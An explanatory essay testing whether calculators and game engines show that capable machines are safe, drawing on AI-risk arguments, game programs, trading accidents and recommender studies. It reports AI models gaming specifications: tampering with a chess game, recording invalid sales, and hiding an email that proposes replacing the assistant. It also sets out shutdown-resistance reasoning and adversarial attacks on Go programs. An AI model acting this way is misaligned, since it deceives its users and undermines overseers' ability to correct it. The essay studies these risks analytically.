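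The web developer Maciej Cegłowski used pets to argue that intelligence doesn't bring control. In MIRI's paraphrase of his talk, Stephen Hawking was far cleverer than a cat, but he couldn't predict a cat's behaviour very well, and his physical limitations meant he could do little to control one. Einstein could probably have got a cat into its carrier, but he would have used his hands rather than his intellect. Cegłowski also mentioned that emus outmanoeuvred the Australian army when it tried to massacre them in the 1930s.

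MIRI answers that an internet connection is now enough to trade shares, hire staff, phone people and rent computers. An AI that needed to move a cat could pay someone to do it. People are also easier to influence than cats, because they act on chains of reasoning and can be persuaded, paid or blackmailed through text alone. As for the emus, repeated encounters favour the side that adapts. People once chased rats with clubs, for example, but now use traps, poison and birth control.

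The example of Hawking's cat shows that intelligence brings little control without means of acting. It therefore matters what a machine is connected to, and MIRI's reply is strong only for machines connected to such means. The example is less convincing about people and cats in general, because even if one person may struggle with one cat, people collectively decide where most pet cats live, what they eat and whether they breed.

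### Would a capable machine use its abilities against people?

Abilities of this kind wouldn't matter much in a machine that had no use for them. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini's review of arguments for catastrophic risk, *Artificial Intelligence*, separates the reasons to think AI might seek power from the reasons to think it might obtain it. The case that it might seek power has two parts.

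Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that a machine can be highly intelligent and have almost any objective. He calls this the orthogonality thesis because he pictures intelligence and final objectives as two axes at right angles. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end, and that skill doesn't determine the end. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car, which won't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 just because it has become a better driver. Bostrom makes some small exceptions. A very simple machine might have no room for a very complicated objective, and an intelligent one with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent. He also says that the thesis is about what is possible, and that giving a machine the objective you want may be difficult in practice.

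Some people doubt that a brilliant machine could pursue something pointless or cruel. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a program couldn't be clever enough to subvert human society to achieve its objectives without understanding the problems it was causing for people. Russell replies that the program might understand those problems perfectly well but not act on them unless its objective took them into account. Philosophers who believe in objective moral facts have a more serious doubt, since they may think that anyone who fully grasped those facts would act on them. *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) examines this view, moral realism, as one of four possible weaknesses in the framework. Bostrom's answer is that a machine might plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp moral facts. This defends the thesis that high intelligence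 is compatible with bad goals, but partly by defining intelligence to exclude morality.

The second part is that very different objectives lead to some of the same instrumental goals, which are useful for achieving almost anything. Omohundro (2008) argued, for example, that unless its designers take special precautions, a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives some of the reasons. The robot needs computing power to choose its moves, and money would buy it chess books and tutors. Copies in different places would make the loss of any one of them less serious.

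Bostrom lists five goals of this kind: staying in existence, keeping the same final objective, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Benthall noticed that self-improvement and technology are also among the six superpowers. A machine with these goals would therefore have reason to seek some of the abilities that would make it hard to control.

Bostrom imagines something close to a calculator, a superintelligence whose only final objective is to calculate the decimal places of pi. That objective has nothing to do with people or power, but more computers would let the machine calculate more decimals, and people might switch it off or want the computers for something else. It would destroy humanity if it expected that to yield more decimals than cooperating. A pocket calculator shows a few digits of pi and stops. Both machines do arithmetic, but Bostrom's is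 dangerous because it also has an open-ended objective and the intelligence to pursue it.

A modest objective wouldn't necessarily solve this. In a footnote, Bostrom considers an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to keep checking that there really are 32. It would stop only if checking had a drawback or it had something better to do. This rests on the strong assumption that the machine tries to maximise its expected score and never settles for good enough. Bostrom also says that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks advanced technology or has rivals of similar strength. He dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Nobody would say that people have a drive to file a tax return, even though filing one helps them get many of the things they want.

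Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018) objects that Omohundro's chess robot makes no sense. A chess program searches through board positions, and its objective applies only to them, so no amount of computing power would lead it to steal money for tutors. This is a good reason not to worry about ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro's robot can also consider actions in the world. The objection therefore shows why the list of things a calculator lacks should include a model of the world.

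Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker make a broader objection. LeCun says that AI will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Pinker says that stories of robots deposing their masters project a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. They are right that a wish to dominate isn't part of being intelligent, as the orthogonality thesis implies. But Russell replies that leaving the wish out won't help, because a machine will still protect itself and acquire resources as steps towards whatever objective people do build in.

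Russell's reply works only for machines that pursue objectives, and he overstates it when he calls these steps inevitable for any objective. A machine has very little reason to acquire anything if it can complete its objective in a second with what it already has. LeCun and Pinker could therefore make the narrower claim that people will build machines with limited objectives, or with none in the relevant sense. MIRI agrees that limited tasks might avoid the danger, but warns that machines won't have limited objectives by default, because it is easier to specify maximising something than doing just enough of it. Companies may also give up profits if they choose the limited version.

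### The off switch

A calculator is easy to switch off because nothing in it represents the switch or depends on staying on. But a machine with an objective it can achieve only by continuing to run has a reason to prevent shutdown. Omohundro (2016) argues in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that if your goal is to play good chess, and being off means playing none, "you should try to keep yourself from being turned off." He says some adults have angrily disagreed with this at his lectures.

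Russell says that a superintelligent machine could resist being switched off without wanting to live. It would only have to recognise that it can't achieve its objective while it is off. He compares "just switch it off" to the advice that you can beat AlphaGo by putting your stones on the right squares. The advice is correct, but AlphaGo is better than you at working out which squares those are.

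A machine's incentive to resist being switched off depends on how capable it is. Suppose that completing its objective is worth 100 points to an agent, and that there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 80 points. Trying to disable the switch takes effort worth 5 points, and if people catch the agent trying, they will switch it off at once. An agent with a 50% chance of success can expect 45 points from trying, so it leaves the switch alone. An agent that is certain to succeed can expect 95, so it disables the switch. Trying becomes the better choice when the chance of success exceeds 85%. The weaker agent appears obedient even though it has the same objective as the stronger one, so its good behaviour is little evidence of how the stronger one would act.

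This calculation assumes that the agent is sure of its objective. As a remedy, Russell proposes building machines that try to do what people want while being uncertain what that is. Suppose such a machine estimates that its plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 points to its user and a 20% chance of leaving the user 20 points worse off. Going ahead is worth 4 points on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20). If the machine waits, and the user allows a good plan but switches the machine off to stop a bad one, the average is 8 points (0.8 × 10). So the machine does better by leaving its off switch alone. If it were certain that the plan was good, it would gain nothing from waiting, because both choices would be worth 10 points.

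Russell reports that, in general, a robot uncertain about a person's preferences never loses by letting the person switch it off. In the example, this depends on the user being able to tell a good plan from a bad one. It also depends on people building machines with this uncertainty, and Russell wrote in 2022 that developers built almost all AI systems to pursue fixed objectives. So the off-switch argument shows that people's ability to switch off a capable machine depends on how they design it, not that every such machine would resist. A calculator needs no special design to be switched off.

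### Scoring four machines

The table scores typical designs of four machines on the five features, and some entries are debatable. A chatbot that only answers questions has great breadth and knows a lot about people, but it usually acts only by sending text to whoever asked, though that text can persuade. Developers can turn the same chatbot into an agent by giving it a task, access to computers and accounts, and somewhere to keep notes. The underlying model needn't become more intelligent, so a test of intelligence alone could miss the change.

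| Feature | Calculator | Chess engine | Question-answering chatbot | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth across domains | None | None | Wide | Wide |
| An objective pursued over time | None | Winning, within one game | Little beyond the current answer | Yes, for as long as the task lasts |
| A model of the world and of people | None | The board and the opponent's possible moves | Extensive but unreliable | Extensive but unreliable, with the chance to check it |
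| Means of acting | A display | Moves on a board | Text to the user | Whatever computers, accounts and services it can reach |
| Ability to learn or get help | None | Usually none during play | Some, within a conversation | Can search for information, keep notes and, if allowed, use other programs or hire people |

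## Do chess and Go programs make a better example than calculators?

A sceptic who drops the calculator example can use game programs instead. A chess engine plans many moves ahead and pursues an objective, winning, against an opponent who is trying to stop it. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, taught itself to play. Programs like these have been superhuman at their games for years, and none has planned against people outside the game.

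Chess and Go programs are better evidence than calculators because they pursue an objective more skilfully than any human, and people who worry about capable machines with objectives might have expected at least a little trouble from them. How reassuring the lack of trouble is depends on the reason for it, which people were already debating when chess programs played no better than amateurs.

### Wiener and Samuel

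In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, used IBM's checkers programs as an example of machines that surpass their makers. A simple game program scores each legal move by adding up factors such as the pieces it would win and how freely its own pieces could move, each with a fixed weight. A learning program also reviews past games and adjusts the weights to fit the ones that ended in a win. Wiener wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could clearly outplay the person who had programmed it. He concluded that these programs "most definitely escape" from the completely effective control of their makers.

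Checkers itself didn't worry him, but he thought people might well use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The machines would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably leave nobody alive. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, a machine might win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything else, including the country's survival.

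People might also be too slow to step in. Wiener compared them to a driver who hits the wall before he can react. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner could go bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He advised checking, before starting such a machine, that its purpose is what people actually want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". Russell raised the same worry about objectives nearly sixty years later in *Human Compatible*.

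Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program at IBM and lost to it, replied in *Science* that September. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will". He argues that nothing comes out of it that hasn't gone in, unless it malfunctions. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from those by following the programmer's rules. Samuel says that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

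Wiener's argument requires only subsidiary intentions. His war machine has no will either. Its programmers intend it to win the war game, and it derives the rest from that goal. In a sense, nothing comes out that they didn't put in, but they don't know everything that follows from it, just as Samuel didn't know which moves would beat him. Wiener mentioned a genie and other magical helpers mainly because they take orders literally.

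But Wiener exaggerated when he said that the checkers program had escaped control. Samuel couldn't foresee its moves or beat it, but he could still switch it off, and it couldn't do anything except play checkers. Wiener made the calculator argument's mistake in reverse by drawing an alarming conclusion about machines in general from skill at one task. His warning becomes serious only when he considers a machine that is connected to weapons and leaves people too little time to react.

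Samuel didn't change his mind. The abstract of Samuel (1962), *Artificial Intelligence: A Frontier of Automation*, opens by calling AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. Samuel acknowledged that computers had improved far more than Wiener expected, but he still agreed with Wiener's claim in the earlier paper that the danger from machines came only from "our own stupidities and shortcomings", not from any will of their own.

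Wiener's 1960 argument is consistent with that too, since choosing a bad purpose is a human shortcoming. The two men disagreed about whether people would notice the mistake in time. Two decades without a disaster support Samuel's view only to the extent that people had given learning machines the kind of job Wiener had in mind.

### How Deep Blue chose a move

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), which introduced AlphaZero, describes how a conventional chess engine works and says that Deep Blue's design was very similar.

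The engine considers its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on for as many moves ahead as it has time for. It scores the position at the end of each line by adding up features that experts chose, such as the value of the pieces, the pawn structure and the safety of the king, each multiplied by a weight. If a capture or a check is still pending, the engine plays it out first, because the score is only reliable in a quiet position. Then it works backwards from the scores, assuming that it will pick the best move for itself and that its opponent will pick the worst one for the engine.

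Suppose the engine is choosing between moves A and B, and scores positions in pawns. After A, the opponent has two replies, which lead to positions worth +3 and +1 to the engine. The opponent will pick the second, so A is worth +1. After B, the first reply the engine examines leads to a position worth −2. The opponent could choose that reply, so B is worth at most −2, and the engine can reject it without examining the other replies. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, saves a lot of computation without changing the engine's choice.

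Deep Blue did much of this on specialised chips. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, puts each chip's speed at 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. The machine had 480 chips and in practice averaged about 200 million positions a second.

### How AlphaZero taught itself

AlphaZero started with only the rules of the game. It uses a neural network instead of features designed by experts. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a value between −1 and +1 that estimates the game's result.

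To choose a move, AlphaZero simulates many continuations from the current position. In each one it favours moves that the network rates as likely, moves that have scored well so far, and moves that it hasn't tried much yet. Then it counts how often it tried each first move. If it tried one move in 700 out of 1,000 simulations, it either always plays that move or picks it with 70% probability, depending on the setting.

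The network begins with random numbers, so at first AlphaZero plays at random. It improves by playing against itself. Each game ends with a result *z*, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win, and training then adjusts the network to make this quantity smaller:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures how wrong the network's value *v* was. If the network gave a position 0.6 and went on to lose, the term is (−1 − 0.6)², or 2.56. If it went on to win, the term is 0.16. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities, *p*, towards π, the proportions from the simulations. The network therefore learns to guess immediately what previously took a long search to find. The last term keeps the network's internal numbers, θ, from growing too large, and *c* sets how strongly it does so.

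AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess engine, after four hours of training, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the practice games. In a 100-game match run by Silver and colleagues, the fully trained version lost no games to Stockfish. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

### Why the objective stays on the board

Deep Blue and AlphaZero both choose moves by their consequences, but the only consequences they can represent are positions in the game. Their only actions are legal moves, and the rules determine the result from the final position. A dishonest human player might distract the opponent or bribe the arbiter. Either tactic might win AlphaZero more games, but its search doesn't represent an opponent who can be distracted or an arbiter who can be bribed. It doesn't represent being unplugged either, so AlphaZero can't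 choose moves to prevent that.

A chess or Go program can't represent people or act on them, however good it gets at its game, so its good behaviour is almost no evidence about a planner that can do both. It is decent evidence that planning, having an objective and learning without a teacher aren't dangerous by themselves, which should encourage those who propose building only narrow systems.

AlphaZero's training method is fairly general, but the programs it produced are narrow. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm and network design, and almost the same settings, for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. But they trained a separate copy for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. A sceptic can therefore rely on the limits of existing game programs, but can't assume that people will use the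 method only for games.

In the eighth chapter of *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines a Go program without these limits. During training, AlphaGo plays against a near copy of itself, so it wins about half its games no matter how good it becomes. The imagined program, AlphaGo++, doesn't assume that the board is the whole world, because that would leave too much unexplained, such as where the opponent's moves come from. By experimenting, it works out that it is running on a computer and that other beings probably exist outside it. It learns to communicate with them through patterns of stones, and eventually persuades them to change its reward so that it always registers a win. Russell concludes that a sufficiently capable machine built to maximise a reward signal will take control of the signal.

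AlphaGo++ differs from AlphaGo in the very property that confines AlphaGo to Go, so the story doesn't predict how better Go programs will behave. The hardest part to believe is that AlphaGo++ discovers the outside world from Go games, which contain very little information about anything else. But a language model doesn't need to discover the world this way, because its developers train it on an enormous amount of text about the world, including computers and chess.

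### A general system at the chessboard

In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, told reasoning models to beat a chess engine. Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Some of the models tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay the engine.

The engine was better at chess, but it was the models that acted outside the game. They could do so because they had information about the computer running the game and had access to actions other than legal moves. If skill at the task made a machine dangerous, the engine should have been the greater worry. This result is a problem for the calculator argument, which judges machines by that skill.

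It doesn't follow that the models wanted power or would have resisted being switched off. The researchers had asked for a win, and tampering was one way to get it. A model may have misunderstood what they would accept, which is much less sinister than understanding it and tampering anyway. The study was also narrow. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes it as a test in "a single toy" setting.

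Their own study tests for the same tendency in eight settings other than chess. They count an action as specification gaming if it scores highly on the measure used to judge the model but isn't what the developers or users intended. In one setting, the model is a salesperson on the last day of the quarter. Its valid sales fall short of the quota, but it could reach the quota by recording invalid ones, such as by claiming a colleague's sale. In another, the model has to complete a set of written tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty, and the grading program only checks that the answer is in the right format.

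In a third setting, the model is an email assistant that tells its user which messages to read. One message suggests replacing the assistant with a better one. For comparison, the researchers ran a version in which the message suggests replacing the user's assistant for the chat program Slack instead. They counted only how much more often the model hid the message about itself. This is a sensible control, since a model might tell people to ignore any message that looks like an advertisement.

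Every leading model tested gamed its specification at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. Of the three 2025 models Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, Grok 4 did it most often of all the models tested, and the two Claude models did it least. A model that invents a sale to reach its quota is a very small-scale example of Wiener's nominal victory on points.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of models, where developers had made one model in each pair by adding reasoning training to the other. In every pair, the model with reasoning training gamed its specification more often, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The increase was far larger in coding settings than elsewhere. Telling models not to exploit a particular flaw, or giving them a way to abandon the task, reduced the gaming substantially but didn't eliminate it.

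Some of this increase may come from ability rather than inclination, because the models without reasoning training sometimes couldn't get far enough in a complicated task to cheat at it. A couple of the settings are also somewhat artificial. In one, the researchers tell the model that a particular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question will score the most points, and a model that picks it could reasonably think it is doing what they asked. The sales and email settings are more convincing. They are also closer to the jobs that companies might give to a general system, and no chess engine could do them.

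### Beating superhuman Go programs

If a machine can be far better than people and still lose to a simple trick, perhaps people could defeat a hostile superintelligence. Go programs are the best evidence for this hope.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues, including Russell, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo, and let it query KataGo's network to see how KataGo would respond. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After they blocked that strategy, they trained a new adversary that gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically rates its chances of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only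 one move before the capture.

The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, though training it took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. Human amateurs can beat the adversary, so it isn't a good Go player. A Go expert on the research team studied its games and then, without help from a computer, won over 90% of his own against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anybody.

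In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways of fixing the problem. The first, which KataGo's developers had already tried, was to start some of the training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The second was to run nine rounds of training in which the adversary and KataGo took turns learning to beat each other. The third was to build a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type was to blame. They then trained new adversaries against each of the resulting programs.

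The table gives some results from both papers. "Visits" measure how much the Go program searches before each move. Tseng and colleagues put the superhuman threshold for KataGo at 64 visits.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on attack positions | 512 | 91% |
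| KataGo in May 2024, trained on more of them | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences stopped most of the attacks that the programs had already met and made new ones harder to find. One adversary won 81% of its games against the arms-race version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. But no version was safe from a newly trained adversary, and most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring. Tseng and colleagues say that people can easily defend against all of these variations.

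A sceptic can fairly conclude that a machine can be superhuman on average and still be beatable, so we shouldn't picture a superintelligence as a perfect player that can't be fooled. But the attackers had advantages that people might not have against a dangerous general system. Their adversary could play as many games as it needed against a copy that never changed, and losing had no consequences. The expert who won by hand could learn from the adversary's games. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

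People who worry about AI can conclude instead that a long record of excellent performance can hide a serious flaw. Neither the enormous number of games KataGo had played against itself nor three years of public use had revealed the problem. A general system trained to behave safely might similarly behave well in every situation its developers think to test, then fail in an unusual one. Tseng and colleagues expect reliability to be even harder to achieve in other domains, where the rules are less clear and an attacker has more options. Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so other AI systems may not all have flaws this bad. When KataGo fails, it only loses a game, but they point out that similar failures in financial trading or self-driving cars could be disastrous.

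## Have machines that outperform people at one task really done no harm?

Some machines that outperform people at one task have done harm, though no machine has taken over the world. The calculator argument's premise is true if it is only that there has been no takeover, but much of the argument's appeal comes from the broader, false belief that such machines have been harmless. Some of the clearest evidence of harm comes from financial trading, where programs beat people mainly on speed, as calculators do.

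### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in about 36 minutes, an event now called the Flash Crash. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, had its biggest fall in points within a day up to that time. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the federal agencies that regulate futures and shares. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes it at length and adds an analysis of the trading records. The two aren't fully independent, because the official account of what set off the crash drew on an early version of that analysis.

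At 2:32 p.m., with markets already volatile, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. It was selling the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The company could have given the job to a broker or one of its own traders, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Instead, it used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume the whole market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

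That rule works well when heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers, which isn't the case in a panic. For example, if 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program tries to sell 900 in the next. If alarmed traders push the volume up to 80,000, the program tries to sell 7,200, even if the price is falling fast. Those numbers are invented, but during the crash the volume per minute was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day.

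High-frequency traders, firms whose programs can buy and sell within milliseconds, were among the first buyers. Later they sold what they held and took the last good offers before slower traders could react. By 2:45 p.m. the contract had lost 5.1% of its value in 13 minutes, and buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

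Individual shares took longer to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades, many of them for small investors, went through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled these trades as obvious errors. By 3:08 p.m. most prices were back to normal.

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders worsened the 2010 Flash Crash but didn't cause it. They also think such crashes probably do little harm to markets' ability to direct money where it is needed. The damage came from speed, from a crude instruction that people had chosen, and from the programs' effects on one another, which someone testing each program alone could easily have missed.

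### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Two years later, Knight Capital's own software nearly destroyed the company. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges, malfunctioned for about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), explains how this happened. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

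In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. The function included a counter that stopped it once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never retested the old function, which would now send orders indefinitely if anything started it. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that was supposed to replace Power Peg, and reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician didn't install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work.

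When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the signal correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and owed about $3.15 billion of other shares that it had sold without owning.

Before trading began that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault, the first at about 8:01, but staff didn't usually read emails of that type. Once trading began, senior staff saw an enormous position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked that limit to anything that could stop the orders. Its engineers tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

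A machine that does nothing to prevent its own shutdown can still do a lot of damage before anyone decides to shut it down. Knight's router had no representation of an off switch and no reason to protect itself. People could have disconnected it at any time, but they didn't know what was wrong, and Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect it. Like Wiener's driver, Knight couldn't react in time, and it lost an average of about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes.

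A faulty installation caused the harm, and speed made it much larger. According to the SEC, a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have prevented it. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, so some other traders got worse prices than they should have and some got better ones. But Knight bore most of the cost, coming close to bankruptcy and later paying a $12 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

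The software was broken, but the router could do so much damage only because it was superhuman at sending orders. A clerk who misunderstood 212 orders in the same way couldn't have placed 4 million trades before someone noticed.

### Calculating for weapons

Calculators have a less harmless history than the argument suggests. At Berkeley in 1942, the physicists Stanley Frankel and Eldred Nelson assembled a group of people who used mechanical desk calculators to estimate how much material an atomic bomb would need and how effective it would be. *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021) traces how their results helped persuade a conference of leading physicists that a bomb was feasible. The government's uranium committee then recommended that the United States commit to building one.

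Frankel and Nelson set up a similar group at Los Alamos, the wartime weapons laboratory, in 1943. It began with about a dozen volunteers, many of them married to the laboratory's scientists. The physicists relied heavily on calculation because they couldn't solve their equations exactly and had too little time and material to settle everything by experiment. In a separate account for the laboratory, Lewis says that these human computers and a set of punched-card machines made it possible to field two bomb designs in only 27 months. He works at Los Alamos and argues that historians have neglected its computing, so he has some reason to stress its importance. But he gives a large share of the credit to people rather than machines.

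The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki less than a month after the first test in July 1945, killing more than 100,000 people. Desk calculators are not to blame for that, since people chose what to calculate, but for the same reason they should not be praised for being harmless. The claim that calculators have harmed no one is true if it means that they never acted on their own, but then we learn little from it about what people can do with a powerful machine.

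Electronic computers soon had a bigger part in this work. *December 1945*, a short history from the American Physical Society, describes how the US Army paid for ENIAC, an early programmable electronic computer, to calculate the paths of artillery shells. One path took a person about 40 hours to work out. When the Army showed ENIAC to the public in February 1946, the *New York Times* reported that it had done in two hours what "would have kept busy 100 trained men for a whole year", though women did most such work. Like the calculator in Russell's example, ENIAC was electronic and superhuman at arithmetic.

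The war ended before ENIAC was ready to help with artillery. Its first real job, on 10 December 1945, was a problem from Los Alamos. The six women who programmed the machine didn't know what the problem was for, and the program remains classified. *Neutronics Calculation Advances at Los Alamos* (2021) says the purpose was to test whether the "Super", an early idea for a hydrogen bomb, could work. There wasn't enough of the necessary material to find out by experiment. By the end of 1948, according to *Engineering the Miracle of the ENIAC* (2014), the machine was "a lynchpin of the American nuclear weapons program". No country has used a hydrogen bomb in war, so the harm from ENIAC's work on that weapon has been more in the danger it added than in deaths.

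A more recent case involves AI, and nobody was hurt. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals wanted to show a security conference how someone could misuse drug-discovery software. In 2022 they reported that, in under six hours, their model had proposed some 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be toxic. They stopped there and tested none of them, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, so nobody knows how many of the predictions are right.

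Outside experts disagreed about how much this matters. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University said past weapons programmes had shown "time and again" that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought such speed could still help someone trying to make a weapon. Both could be right, since a list of candidates might save time and still leave most of the difficult work undone.

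With ENIAC and the drug-discovery model, the danger comes from the people who choose the machine's task. This is a serious reason to care about who has access to powerful narrow systems, and it is why Urbina's group proposed checks on users. But this is a worry about misuse, while people use the calculator argument to reply to the fear of losing control of the machine itself.

### Did recommendation algorithms damage democracy?

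Russell relies most on recommendation algorithms, which are also the hardest case to judge. They choose which posts or videos each person sees, for far more people than human editors could serve. In his *IEEE Spectrum* article, he says that social media algorithms learn to get more clicks "by manipulating human preferences, with disastrous consequences for democratic systems".

In *Human Compatible*, Russell explains that an algorithm designed to maximize clicks can show people what they already like, but it can also change them so that their clicks are easier to predict. People with extreme political views may be more predictable, so the algorithm may push users towards extremes. It can do this without understanding politics or modelling the human mind, because trial and error on a very large number of users would be enough. If Russell is right, a narrow system with a badly chosen objective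 has already harmed whole societies, and the safety record of narrow systems is much worse than the trading accidents suggest.

Scott Alexander was unconvinced. In his Slate Star Codex review, he cites a study which found that social media use didn't increase support for right-wing populism, and that people who used online media more were if anything less likely to support it. He adds that correlational studies are always bad, and heavy internet users do differ from other people in many ways. He also cites studies which found that YouTube's algorithm doesn't tend to radicalise viewers and may do the opposite. Some people had told him that earlier versions of the algorithm, which the studies didn't cover, were much worse.

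Experiments give better evidence. For one published in *Science* in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. For three months around the 2020 US election, they gave some consenting users of the two platforms a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. The researchers detected no change in the users' political knowledge or hostility to the other party.

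This is evidence against the view that the algorithm quickly makes each user more extreme and that removing it would quickly reverse the effect, but it is much weaker evidence about the long run. Three months may be too short to undo years of use, and changing one person's feed doesn't change the friends, politicians and newspapers that have already adapted to what gets clicks.

Later studies offer more support for Russell's view. In 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues reported in *PNAS Nexus* that Twitter's ranking promoted angrier posts and more hostility towards political opponents than a chronological feed did. Users said they didn't prefer the political posts it picked. In 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues reported in *Nature* on an experiment with X, formerly Twitter. Switching people from a chronological feed to the algorithm moved some of their political opinions in a conservative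 direction over seven weeks, but switching people the other way had no comparable effect. That might explain why Guess's group found so little, since they only tested turning the algorithm off.

There is good evidence that an algorithm that maximises engagement can show people things they wouldn't choose, and some evidence that it can shift their opinions. None of these experiments shows that the algorithms made users more predictable, which is the mechanism Russell proposes. The claim of "disastrous consequences for democratic systems" also goes well beyond the evidence, though an effect on a whole society would be very hard to measure, because there is no similar society without social media to compare it with. Slate Star Codex warns that if people who fear superintelligence also endorse every alarm about present-day AI, and some of those alarms turn out to be silly, the public may stop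 listening to them.

### What remains of the clean record

Superhuman skill at one task doesn't make a machine harmless. Still, none of these machines sought power or tried to stop people from correcting it. The trading programs did limited harm before people or automatic safeguards stopped them. The bombs did far more harm, but people decided to build and use them.

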